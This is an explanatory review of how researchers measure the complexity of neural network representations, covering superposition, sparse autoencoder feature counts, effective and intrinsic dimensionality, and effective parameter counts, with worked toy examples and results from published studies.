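# Measuring the complexity of representations inside trained neural networks

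## What does it mean for a network's representations to be complex?

A trained neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers before it produces an answer. These lists are its internal representations, and they carry whatever the network has extracted from the input. Interpretability researchers try to read them, which is much harder for some networks than for others. A measure of how complex the representations are would let researchers compare networks, follow one through training, or deliberately build a complex one. Researchers have not agreed on a measure, but five candidates are in use: effective dimensionality, the number of active features in a learned dictionary, description length, the local learning coefficient (LLC) and circuit size. These come from different fields and do not measure the same object.

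### Inside a network

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and computes a new list. Each number in the new list is the output of one neuron, which multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, then adds up the products and an offset called a bias. Most layers then apply a simple nonlinear function to each sum. A common one is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The list a layer outputs for a given input is the layer's activation on that input. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones.

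After training, a network's weights are fixed, but its activations change with each input. A representation is the way a layer's activations encode information across a set of inputs. A single activation is only a point, so we have to compare many to see the encoding.

The easiest encoding to read would have each neuron represent one property of the input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes such a case, an image network in which one neuron fires only for the colour red and another only for a dog's snout. Some real neurons behave like this, but they seem to be rare in language models, where many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for directions instead of individual neurons. A layer's activation can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes,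 usually as a direction in that space. The further the activation extends along the direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

The word "feature" is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions: any function of the input, a property that humans can understand, or a property that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They use the third but concede that it is slightly circular and don't commit to it.

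Directions need not be perpendicular, so a layer can encode more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap makes one feature's presence look like a faint presence of others, an effect known as interference. Interference stays low if most features are absent from most inputs, and spaces with many dimensions have room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Neurons can also respond to unrelated things for other reasons, even when a layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

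Researchers separate overlapping features by training a second, small network on the first one's activations. This network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), approximates an activation h as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that computes a code z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), which has more entries than h, and then rebuilds the activation as ĥ = W_dec z, where each column of W_dec is one dictionary direction. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises total activity in the code, so that most entries of z are zero on any given input. The nonzero entries are the active features. The researcher chooses λ, which sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

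A circuit describes a computation that a network performs, while features and neurons describe what the network holds at one point in its computation. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation, with components or features as its nodes and the flow of information between them as its edges. In practice, people look for a part of the network that can still produce one behaviour when they remove the rest. A well-known example in language models is a pair of attention heads (components that carry information from one position in a text to another) that together let the model continue a pattern from earlier in its input.

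### Five features in two neurons

Superposition is easiest to see in a small network. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress five features of differing importance into two neurons and then reconstruct them. When all five features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones on separate axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

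An idealised version of that last network is a good example because everything about it is known. Its input x is a list of five feature values. Each feature is active independently with probability 0.1. An active feature has a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and an inactive one is 0. The two neurons compute h = Wx, where the five columns of W are directions of length 1 spaced 72 degrees apart. The output is x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The encoder and decoder share the same ten weights (hence "tied" weights), and there are five biases, so the network has fifteen parameters.

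Suppose only the first feature is on, with value 1. Before adding the biases and applying the ReLU, the decoder outputs 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours on the pentagon, and −0.81 for each of the other two. The ReLU sets the negative outputs to zero. Biases of −0.31 would also remove the false outputs for the neighbours, but they would reduce the correct output to 0.69.

The problem is worse when the first and third features are both on at 1. Their directions add up to a vector of length 0.62 that points exactly along the second feature's direction. The two neurons then have the same values as they would if only the second feature were on, at 0.62, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart. Such collisions are uncommon because no feature is on for 59% of inputs, exactly one is on for 33%, and two or more are on for only 8%. Superposition is therefore practical when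 features are rarely on.

Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what generalises from their toy models to real networks.

### Four things called complexity

Ask whether this little network is complex and the answer depends on what one is looking at.

The complexity of a task depends on the mapping from inputs to wanted outputs, not on the network that learns it. *Robust and efficient enriched representation with intrinsic neuronal heterogeneity* (2024) measures this for tasks that transform signals over time. It calculates how well the wanted output lines up with an unaltered copy of one of the inputs, then subtracts the result from 1, so plain copying scores 0 and a wholly unrelated output scores 1. An easy task can still produce a crowded representation, as it does in the pentagon network, which only has to copy its input.

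The activations are a different object. In the toy network they have two axes and five features, so it is equally reasonable to call the representation two-dimensional or five-feature. *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) uses "representational complexity" for one specific quantity, the average number of neurons that an observer must read together to get a piece of information about the correct label. This ranges from 1 to the number of neurons in the layer. It measures how widely information is spread across neurons, which is narrower than the name suggests, and the full calculation is practical only for up to about five neurons.

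The complexity of a network's weights can refer to what the network could have learned or to what it did learn. The survey *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (2021) separates the expressive capacity of an architecture, which covers every possible setting of its weights, from the effective complexity of one trained network, whose weights have fixed values. Large networks mostly do better on new data, although classical statistics led people to expect that models past a certain size would do worse. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* that this expectation follows only if capacity and complexity are the same thing. The two can differ because a huge network may have learned a simple solution.

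Complexity can also be measured on the explanation a person would write. For the toy network, a sentence or two about a pentagon explains a lot. A list of every multiplication the network performs on an input is a much worse explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats such a trace as valid, causal and open to refutation, but marks it down as "highly complex". At the other extreme, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, note that one can truthfully describe any component as a mathematical function without explaining anything. They therefore score an explanation in two parts: its length, and the further information needed to correct it until it matches the network. The second part measures faithfulness, or how closely an explanation reproduces what the full network does. The best explanation is then the shortest one that meets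 a chosen standard of faithfulness. But the length depends on the reader's goals, prior knowledge and computing power, so Gauderis and colleagues bound it with a quantity they can calculate from the network's own structure.

The five candidate measures apply to different things. Effective dimensionality and feature counts describe activations. The LLC describes weights, and only in relation to a particular loss. Circuit size measures the part of the network's computation that produces one behaviour. Description length can apply to any of these or to a written explanation, so a figure in bits means little unless one knows what the bits describe. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) treat short descriptions of a network's activations, its parameters and its computation as separate goals, and they know of no general measure of simplicity for the last.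 They also argue that, in practice, methods that approximate a layer with simpler functions of its activations give accounts that are hard to relate back to the weights, which do the actual computing.

### Why performance cannot stand in for complexity

It would save trouble to read complexity off a network's results. The training loss is the obvious place to look, and it fails quickly.

In addition modulo 113, a standard exercise, a network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and must return the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. There are 12,769 possible pairs. The network can store a separate answer for every pair in its training data or find the rule, and either way its training loss can fall almost to zero. DeMoss and colleagues argue that a lookup table explains all the data but takes as much information to store as the answers themselves, so a network that memorises has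 compressed nothing. A network can also memorise its training data long before its accuracy on unseen pairs jumps, a delayed improvement known as grokking. In experiments on modular addition and division, *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports that accuracy on unseen pairs passed 95% between 100 and more than 100,000 training steps after training accuracy passed 99%.

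Accuracy on unseen data separates the network that memorised from the one that learned the rule, but it can miss other differences between networks. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) studied 20 pairs of networks. The two networks in each pair had different training histories, then received the same further training. After 10,000 updates, the two groups averaged 98.6% and 98.5% accuracy, and paired networks disagreed on 2.7% of individual examples. A score for the trace that the different histories left in the internal representations was still 0.153, with a 95% interval from 0.144 to 0.164. This is clearly above zero, though it is hard to say whether it is large.

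Even networks that give identical outputs on every input, not just similar accuracy, can work differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Its networks take the coordinates of a pixel and return its colour, so a single picture shows a network's output for every possible input, and each hidden neuron's activity can also be shown as a picture. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, an experiment that evolved networks in an open-ended search without a fixed target. Kumar and colleagues trained another network by the conventional method to draw the same skull. The two networks' hidden neurons produce very different pictures. The evolved network comes close to handling each regularity of the image once, in one place, while the trained network splits each regularity into disconnected pieces and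 mixes them with unrelated parts of the image.

This is a position paper about a toy domain, and judging which network is messier relies heavily on looking at the pictures. The paper doesn't show how common such mess is in large language models. But a single case is enough to show the narrower point that a network's representation can't be determined from its outputs alone, even when all of them are known.

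### What a good measure has to do

The measure therefore has to depend on what happens inside the network. It should also be well defined, so that two people with the same network and the same data get the same number. This is harder for feature counts, because "feature" has no agreed definition.

Researchers must be able to estimate whatever measure of complexity they choose. The length of the shortest program that outputs a network's weights is well defined for a given programming language, but no general procedure can compute it. DeMoss and colleagues instead use the size of a compressed file, which gives an upper bound that tightens as the compression improves.

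A complexity score should stay the same when a change to the network leaves its function intact. For example, rotating the toy network's pentagon by any angle changes the weights and activations, but the decoder rotates with the encoder, so every output stays the same. For larger networks, Elhage and colleagues describe applying a random invertible transformation to the word embeddings (the vectors that stand for words) and undoing it in the weights that follow, which gives an identical model with completely different axes. A score that changes under such an operation partly measures the choice of coordinates.

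Even a mathematically sound measure may not track interpretability difficulty, meaning how much effort or explanation a person or an automated agent needs to predict or explain the network to a stated standard. Only experiments with interpreters can show whether it does.

The remaining test is whether the score responds when an experimenter changes a setting of the task, data, architecture or training in order to change complexity. In the toy network, an obvious setting is the probability that a feature is active. As Elhage and colleagues lowered this probability, the number of features stored rose from two to four to five. They could check this number because they had defined the features themselves. Bereska and colleagues stress that such a check is unusual, because the true features are available only in toy models.

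## How many dimensions do the activations occupy?

A layer with 4,096 neurons produces activations in a 4,096-dimensional space, but the activations may vary along far fewer dimensions. Effective dimensionality is the number of directions along which they vary substantially. There are several ways to define "substantially", and two definitions can give values that differ by a factor of about a hundred for the same layer of the same language model.

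### Counting directions by variance

To measure the dimensionality of a layer, we run N inputs through the network and record the layer's activation h on each. We then subtract the average activation h̄ and compute the covariance matrix:

C = (1/N) Σ (h − h̄)(h − h̄)ᵀ

The diagonal entries of C are the variances of individual neurons, and the other entries measure how pairs of neurons vary together. The eigenvectors of C are perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance along its eigenvector. Finding these directions is called principal component analysis (PCA). Rotating all the activations rotates the eigenvectors but doesn't change the eigenvalues, so it doesn't change any dimension count based on the eigenvalues.

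One simple count is the number of largest eigenvalues that add up to 90% or 99% of the total variance. This depends on the threshold. The participation ratio needs no threshold:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, PR is exactly k. The effective rank has the same property but uses entropy. It turns each eigenvalue into a share of the total, pᵢ = λᵢ/Σλ, and equals exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). (Some versions compute the shares from the square roots of the eigenvalues.)

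Suppose a layer has four neurons and the eigenvalues are 4, 2, 1 and 1. They sum to 8 and their squares sum to 22, so the participation ratio is 64/22, or about 2.9. The shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which have an entropy of 1.21, so the effective rank is about 3.4. All four directions are needed to reach 90% of the variance. The participation ratio is the lowest of the three because squaring gives the small eigenvalues little weight.

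### Curved data

Variance-based counts can overstate the dimension of data that lie on a curve. Take points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. Their variance is 1/2 along each axis, so the participation ratio and the effective rank are both exactly 2. But one number, the angle, is enough to locate any point on the circle. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of coordinates that describe the data without much loss of information, and for the circle it is 1. *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation* (2024) makes the same point with a sphere, and notes that PCA gives the correct intrinsic dimension only for flat data. (Curvature also causes trouble for dictionaries of straight directions.)

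Most studies of neural networks estimate intrinsic dimension with the two-nearest-neighbour method (TwoNN) or an extension of it. For each point, one measures the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second nearest, and takes the ratio μ = r₂/r₁. The distribution of this ratio depends on the dimension d. The volume of a ball of radius r grows as rᵈ. If the density of points is roughly constant nearby, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball that reaches out to the second neighbour. The ratio μ exceeds some number t only if the nearest neighbour lies within the smaller ball of radius r₂/t, and the chance of that is t⁻ᵈ. The value of d that makes the observed ratios most likely is then

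d = N / Σ ln μᵢ

*Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) derives this kind of result from the volumes of the shells between successive neighbours. Dividing one shell volume by another cancels the density, so the method can pool crowded and sparse regions.

On the circle, half the points have a ratio above 2. In 20 dimensions the median ratio is only 1.035, so the estimate depends on very small differences in distance. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) report in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* that TwoNN is close to the truth up to a dimension of about 20 and moderately underestimates higher dimensions. They treat their larger estimates as lower bounds. Erba, Gherardi and Rotondo (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension estimation for locally undersampled data*, call every existing estimator unreliable when the data have too few points in each neighbourhood.

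The estimated dimension also depends on scale. If the circle is drawn with a thick pencil, it looks two-dimensional at distances smaller than the line's width and one-dimensional at larger distances. Noise in activations can likewise raise the estimate at small scales. Users of TwoNN check for this by discarding part of the data, so that the remaining neighbours are further apart. An extension called GRIDE instead compares the distances from a point to its k-th and 2k-th neighbours. The researcher raises k and looks for a range where the estimate stays level. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) presents GRIDE as more reliable on noisy data.

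### From layer to layer

Ansuini and colleagues used TwoNN to measure intrinsic dimension through the layers of 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that it rises and then falls. In the VGG and ResNet families of networks, the intrinsic dimension of images from a single category climbed to between 100 and 120 at 20–40% of the network's depth, then dropped to around ten at the output. The rise and fall are smaller in AlexNet, an older network. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) remeasured AlexNet and got almost the same curve: 29.7 at the input, 69.1, 65.3 and 38.6 at three intermediate checkpoints, and 28.0, 21.7 and 17.2 in the last three layers.

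This shape seems to come from learning. In an untrained VGG-16, the intrinsic dimension stayed roughly flat across layers. In a small network trained on handwritten digits with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, the dimension grew in the second half of the network. Ansuini and colleagues also counted the PCA directions needed to explain 90% of the variance, but this linear count was much less informative because its profiles were similar for trained and untrained networks. In the last hidden layer of the trained VGG-16, it gave about 200 dimensions, while TwoNN gave 18, so the activations there must lie on a strongly curved surface.

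In that last hidden layer, networks with lower-dimensional representations also tended to be more accurate on new images. The dimension ranged from about 12 for the best network to 25 for AlexNet, and its correlation with accuracy had a magnitude of 0.94 across the 14 networks. However, the work on language models doesn't support a general rule that good networks have low-dimensional representations.

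*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) brought TwoNN to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) write in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* that the earlier study looked mostly at networks for images and proteins, and found an early peak in dimension, a valley and a less consistent second peak. They applied GRIDE to five language models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters: OPT, Llama-3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral. They fed each model 20-token passages from three collections of text, in samples of 10,000 passages (a token is a word or a piece of one). They took the activation at the last token of each passage.

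The intrinsic dimension was in the tens in every model, although each layer has 4,096 neurons. In four of the models it peaked between layer 6 or 7 and layer 20, out of 32. In OPT the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. Scrambling the word order flattened the peak, and in Pythia, the only model measured during training, the peak emerged only as training went on. Small classifiers trained on the activations to detect ill-formed or incoherent sentences reached roughly their best accuracy within the peak, while information about sentence length faded there.

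Here higher dimension was weakly associated with better performance. The rank correlation between the height of the peak and the model's average prediction error was −0.46 (p = 0.09). The depth at which the peak started was more strongly related to error, with earlier peaks going with lower error (correlation 0.65, p = 0.01). Both correlations come from only 15 combinations of model and text. Cheng and colleagues leave open why low dimension accompanies good performance in some settings and high dimension in others. In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) found that the layers with higher intrinsic dimension also tend to best predict brain responses to language.

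*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) seems to show the opposite, that representations are compressed in the middle layers of language models. It studied six models, including the same Llama-3 and a Pythia of the same size. It uses the entropy formula behind the effective rank, but applies it to the tokens within one input and doesn't subtract the average. This entropy falls sharply in the middle layers because the activation of a single token, usually the marker at the start of the text, grows to thousands of times its usual length.

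A single very long activation is enough to cause this collapse. In an input of 1,000 tokens, if the first activation is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, one direction holds at least 99.9% of the total squared length, and the participation ratio is at most 1.002. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the cause by switching off the component that inflates the first token in Llama-3. The entropy then stayed at 0.4–0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. The two findings are compatible because the final activations can spread over a surface with many dimensions across thousands of passages, even though one activation is much longer than the rest within each passage. A reported dimension therefore means little unless we know which activations it was computed from.

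### Sentences with fewer free choices

If dimension measures complexity, it should be lower for simpler data. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*. They generated 17-word sentences from a fixed pattern, filling each slot from its own list of 50 words. The freest version had 12 independent choices. They then tied neighbouring slots in groups of two, three or four, which left six, four or three choices. With groups of three, "strong Thai doctor" and "calm French teacher" could both occur, but "strong French doctor" could not. Each word stayed as frequent as before. They also made scrambled copies of every version. They then measured the dimension of the activations in Llama-3, Mistral and seven sizes of Pythia, using TwoNN and the number of PCA directions that cover 99% of the variance.

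Both measures increased with the number of free choices in every fully trained model. In the Pythia models, the intrinsic dimension ended up around 25 higher for the sentences with the most free choices than for the most tightly coupled ones. These two versions differ by only nine choices, so the estimate can't simply be a count of the choices. Picking one of 50 words may move the activation along several directions.

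When the word order was scrambled, the intrinsic dimension collapsed to a narrow range and the linear count rose. In larger models, the linear count grew in proportion to the number of neurons per layer and reached the thousands, while the intrinsic dimension stayed in the tens. Lee and colleagues then compared both measures with the size of each dataset after compression with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. The rank correlation between the linear count and compressed size was between 0.86 and 1.0 in seven of the nine models, and 0.47 and −0.50 in the other two, both small Pythia models. The intrinsic dimension had no significant correlation with compressed size in any model.

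They conclude that linear dimension reflects the surface variety of the text and intrinsic dimension reflects its meaning. The first claim is well supported, though each correlation is based on only eight kinds of dataset. The second is more speculative, because scrambled sentences are also unlike anything in the training data, and a model might handle them differently for that reason alone.

Lee and colleagues also tried the participation ratio but gave up on interpreting it because it came out below the intrinsic dimension. A flat space that contains a curved surface must have at least as many dimensions as the surface, but the participation ratio doesn't measure the number of dimensions of such a space. For example, the surface of a long, thin cigar has an intrinsic dimension of 2 but a participation ratio close to 1, because nearly all the variance lies along its length. In these models,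 the number of directions given by the participation ratio covered only 60–80% of the variance.

### Counts of parameters with similar names

Some papers use "effective dimensionality" for a property of the weights. The physicist David MacKay introduced this quantity for neural networks in the early 1990s, and Wesley Maddox and colleagues revived it in 2020. Here it is called the effective number of parameters:

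N_eff = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + α)

The λᵢ are now the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Each one measures how sharply the loss curves when the weights move in a particular direction. The constant α sets how much curvature a direction needs to count, and in MacKay's Bayesian treatment it represents how strongly we expect the weights to be small before seeing any data. A direction adds nearly 1 to the sum if its curvature is far above α, and nearly 0 if it is far below. With α = 1 and curvatures of 100, 10, 1 and 0.01, the sum is about 2.4.

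Rotating the toy network's pentagon doesn't change the loss, so at a minimum the loss has zero curvature in that direction. A parameter count based on curvature can therefore include at most fourteen of the fifteen parameters. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is also a kind of parameter count, but it doesn't rely on curvature alone.

Effective degrees of freedom measure something else again: how closely a fitted model follows its training labels. Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, use a version called generalized degrees of freedom:

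GDF = Σ ∂E(ŷᵢ)/∂μᵢ

Here ŷᵢ is the model's prediction for the i-th training example and μᵢ is the expected value of that example's label. If every prediction copies its label, each term is 1 and the total equals the number of examples. If the model always predicts the average label, the total is 1. For yes-or-no labels, Zhou and Landsittel flip a small group of labels, retrain the network, and repeat with other groups until they have flipped every label once. They run this cycle many times. For each example, they then fit a line relating the prediction to the label, and they add up the slopes.

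They tried this on small networks trained on 200 random labels unrelated to the inputs. A network with two binary inputs and 41 parameters scored 3.7. Two binary inputs have four combinations, so the network can make at most four different predictions however many weights it has. With eight continuous inputs and 101 parameters, the score was 178, which exceeds the parameter count and is close to the 200 that would mean the network had memorised every label. A stronger penalty on large weights reduced the score to 116. For the network that scored 178, a rival estimate based on cross-validation gave 404, more than twice the number of labels.

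In this setup, the method needs about 1,000 rounds of training for a single small dataset, which is too many for a large language model. It also measures how a training procedure responds to labels, so two networks with quite different activations could score the same.

### Changes that move the number

The dimensionality of activations is easier to measure, but rescaling a neuron can easily distort it. Suppose the four eigenvalues in the earlier example, 4, 2, 1 and 1, are the variances of four uncorrelated neurons. If we multiply the first neuron's output by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, the network computes the same function, but the neuron's variance rises from 4 to 400. The participation ratio falls from 2.9 to 1.02 and the effective rank from 3.4 to 1.07. Dividing every neuron's activation by its standard deviation first prevents this, but then the result changes when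 the activations are rotated, and a neuron that carries only faint noise counts as much as any other.

Stretching can change the estimated intrinsic dimension a lot, even though it can't change the true one, because a stretched circle is still a closed curve. For each image in a set of handwritten digits, Ansuini and colleagues picked a random amount of brightness and added it to every pixel. This stretched the data strongly in one direction and cut the estimated dimension of the input from about 13 to about 3. A network trained on the altered images still reached about 98% accuracy.

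The measured dimension also depends on the number of inputs. If activations varied equally in all 4,096 directions, the true participation ratio would be 4,096, but a sample of 1,000 activations would give roughly 800. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) propose a correction in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*. It recovers the known dimension of synthetic data and gives stable results on a large language model as the sample size changes.

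Noise, by contrast, raises the participation ratio, because it adds a little variance in every direction. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) encountered both problems when comparing the average activations of tokens across contexts. The variance that caused the noise differed by a factor of 700 between training runs, and better models tended to have more of it, so an uncorrected comparison could have overestimated their dimensionality. The paper corrected for this by splitting the contexts into two halves and keeping only the variation shared by both.

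### Five features, two dimensions

Even a perfect estimate would miss superposition. In the toy network, where h = Wx, the five feature values are independent and have the same variance s², so the covariance of the activations is s²WWᵀ. The squared horizontal parts of the five pentagon directions add up to 5/2, their squared vertical parts also add up to 5/2, and the products of the two parts cancel. So

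C = s²WWᵀ = (5/2)s² I

where I is the 2 × 2 identity matrix. Both eigenvalues are 2.5s², which makes the participation ratio (5s²)² / (2 × 6.25s⁴) = 2 exactly. The effective rank is also 2.

The participation ratio is also 2 for two features on perpendicular axes, and for four features in two opposite pairs along those axes, if all the features have equal variance and their directions have equal length. In idealised versions of the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained on increasingly rare features, the participation ratio would therefore have stayed the same as the number of stored features rose.

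Intrinsic dimension doesn't help count the features here. Among inputs with any feature on, 80% have exactly one, and their activations lie along five straight lines from the origin, so most neighbourhoods are one-dimensional. The rest of the activations fill parts of the plane, which has two dimensions however many features share it. The number of dimensions can't exceed the number of neurons, so counting features in superposition requires looking for their individual directions.

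## How many features does a sparse dictionary find?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns individual feature directions, so it can find more of them than a layer has neurons. Its code z has one number for each dictionary entry, and λ sets how strongly training penalises the code's total activity relative to the reconstruction error. A common variant, the TopK SAE, instead keeps the k largest numbers in the code for each input, sets the rest to zero and is trained on the reconstruction error alone.

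### Four counts from one dictionary

Researchers can get four different feature counts from an SAE. For example, the five-feature toy network might have a ten-entry dictionary in which five entries match the five features and the other five never fire.

- The dictionary size is ten. The researcher chooses it before training, so it isn't a finding about the network.
- The number of entries that fire at least once over a dataset is five. In a real network this tends to grow with the dataset, because rare entries get more chances to fire.
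- The number of entries that fire on one input, which researchers call L0, averages 0.5, since each of the five features is on 10% of the time. In a TopK SAE the researcher sets this number too, through k.
- The number of effective features is five. This is a weighted count over a dataset, in which rare and weak entries count for little.

Bereska and colleagues proposed the last count as a way to measure superposition without knowing the true features. They run the SAE on many inputs, add up each entry's activation, and divide by the total for all entries. This gives entry i's share of the activation:

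pᵢ = Σₛ |zᵢ,ₛ| / Σⱼ Σₛ |zⱼ,ₛ|

where s runs over the inputs and j over the dictionary. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The effective rank applies the same formula to shares of variance. A layer with N neurons has at most N such shares, but a dictionary can have far more than N entries, so F can exceed N. Bereska and colleagues measure superposition as the ratio F/N.

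In the toy network each of the five entries has a share of 1/5, so F = 5 and F/N = 2.5. (No dictionary can read every input correctly here, because some pairs of features produce the same activation as a third feature alone. But the pentagon is symmetric, so the errors affect all five entries equally and the shares stay the same.)

If the first feature were on for 60% of inputs and the others still for 10%, the shares would be 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. F would be 3.4 and the ratio 1.7, although the network would still store five features. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the minimum number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. That is only loosely true, because five independent features need five perpendicular directions however unequal their shares are. With one share of 90% and four of 2.5%, F would be 1.6 and the ratio would be below 1. This is supposed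 to mean there is no superposition, but five directions would still overlap in two neurons.

F can be much smaller than a plain count of entries. If ten entries split 90% of the activation equally and 990 entries split the other 10% equally, F is only 22, but someone interpreting the dictionary still has 1,000 entries to read.

### Tests of the effective count

Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on 100 toy networks, each representing 20 features of decreasing importance with five neurons. The probability that a feature was absent ranged from 0.1% to 99.9%. They took 10,000 activations from each network, trained a 40-entry SAE on them, and compared the resulting F/N with a reference value calculated from the network's weights. The correlation was 0.94. An older measure based on the size of the weights gave values between 0.1 and 0.7 when applied to the SAE, but the correct values were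 between 1 and 4. The high correlation shows that F/N ranks toy networks well, but it would be just as high if every value were too large by the same factor.

They also tested whether F levels off as the dictionary grows, using networks with 64 hidden neurons and a task with a limited number of meaningful features. The input has three groups of four bits and a signal that picks one group, and the network must determine whether that group contains an odd number of ones. The dictionaries had between 32 and 1,024 entries. With λ at 0.1 or above, F levelled off. With λ at 0.01, F was still increasing at the largest dictionary size because the SAE kept splitting features into finer pieces. With λ at 10, the penalty suppressed the features altogether. A stable count therefore needs λ in the right range, and in a language model there is no list of true features to check the choice against.

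For Pythia-70M, a small language model, Bereska and colleagues used existing SAEs with 32,768 entries. F peaked at an early MLP (the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately), whose output has 512 dimensions. About 21,000 entries fired there on text from a large general collection, but F was only 5,600, or 11 per neuron. A figure caption in the same paper gives the peak as 10,000, or 20 per neuron, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Either number means heavy superposition by this measure.

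### Larger dictionaries divide features differently

A single entry in a small dictionary often becomes several entries in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found an entry that responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger dictionary, three entries replaced it, one for letters, one for digits, and one for encoded text (recounted in Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*).

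Leask and colleagues found that larger dictionaries split features from smaller ones and also contained features that the smaller ones had missed entirely. They compared eight SAEs for the same layer of the language model GPT-2 small, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 entries. They inserted entries from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. The error falls if an entry adds information that the smaller SAE lacks, and rises if the entry duplicates information already there, because the reconstruction then includes it twice. Some entries lowered the error and others raised it. Those that lowered it mostly pointed in directions unlike any in the smaller dictionary.

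Larger dictionaries can also combine features. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six entries, one for each colour and each shape, and use two to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary might have nine entries, one for each combination, and use only one. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary. If the blue and square directions are perpendicular and all dictionary directions have length 1, the smaller dictionary needs a total activity of 2 for a blue square, while the larger needs only √2 (about 1.41). If all nine combinations are equally common, F rises from 6 to 9 even though the network is the same and the larger dictionary carries no extra information. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, F would rise from 200 to 10,000.

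To test whether real entries are combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of the first. It split an entry for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that larger dictionaries are unlikely to converge on one correct list of features, and they are unsure whether such a list exists. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes to see which suits the task. Description length offers another way to choose a size.

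Feature absorption distorts the counts less visibly. A general entry stops firing in cases that a more specific entry already covers. For example, an entry for words that begin with S might not fire on "short" because "short" has its own entry. The general entry then has too small a share of the activation, and its label is wrong for some words. Bereska and colleagues use the same weights in the encoder and the decoder partly because this can prevent absorption.

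Both problems arise even when every feature is a straight direction. Curved features cause another. According to Leask and colleagues, Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that activations for the days of the week form a ring when rebuilt from a cluster of GPT-2 dictionary entries. A simple example of a ring is a set of points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, with one active entry allowed per point. If the dictionary has m evenly spaced directions, the squared error is largest halfway between two neighbouring directions, where it equals sin²(π/m). This is 0.15 with 8 entries, 0.04 with 16 and 0.01 with 32. The error keeps falling as the dictionary grows, and F equals m at every size. In experiments reported in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), SAEs with an ordinary sparsity penalty also lowered their loss by covering a circle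 with more entries, though only slightly. The circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and a participation ratio of 2, but its feature count depends on the size of the dictionary.

### Dictionaries for untrained networks

A count of features is supposed to reflect something the network learned. One way to check this is to train SAEs on networks that have learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some copies, they replaced all the weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained weights.

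They then scored how well a language model could explain the entries. The model was given examples of text on which an entry fired and wrote an explanation. It then used the explanation to predict whether highlighted tokens in other examples had activated the entry. In the larger models, entries from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained originals. The gap was wider in the smallest models. In a control that fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, the scores were close to chance, so the test can detect entries with no consistent meaning.

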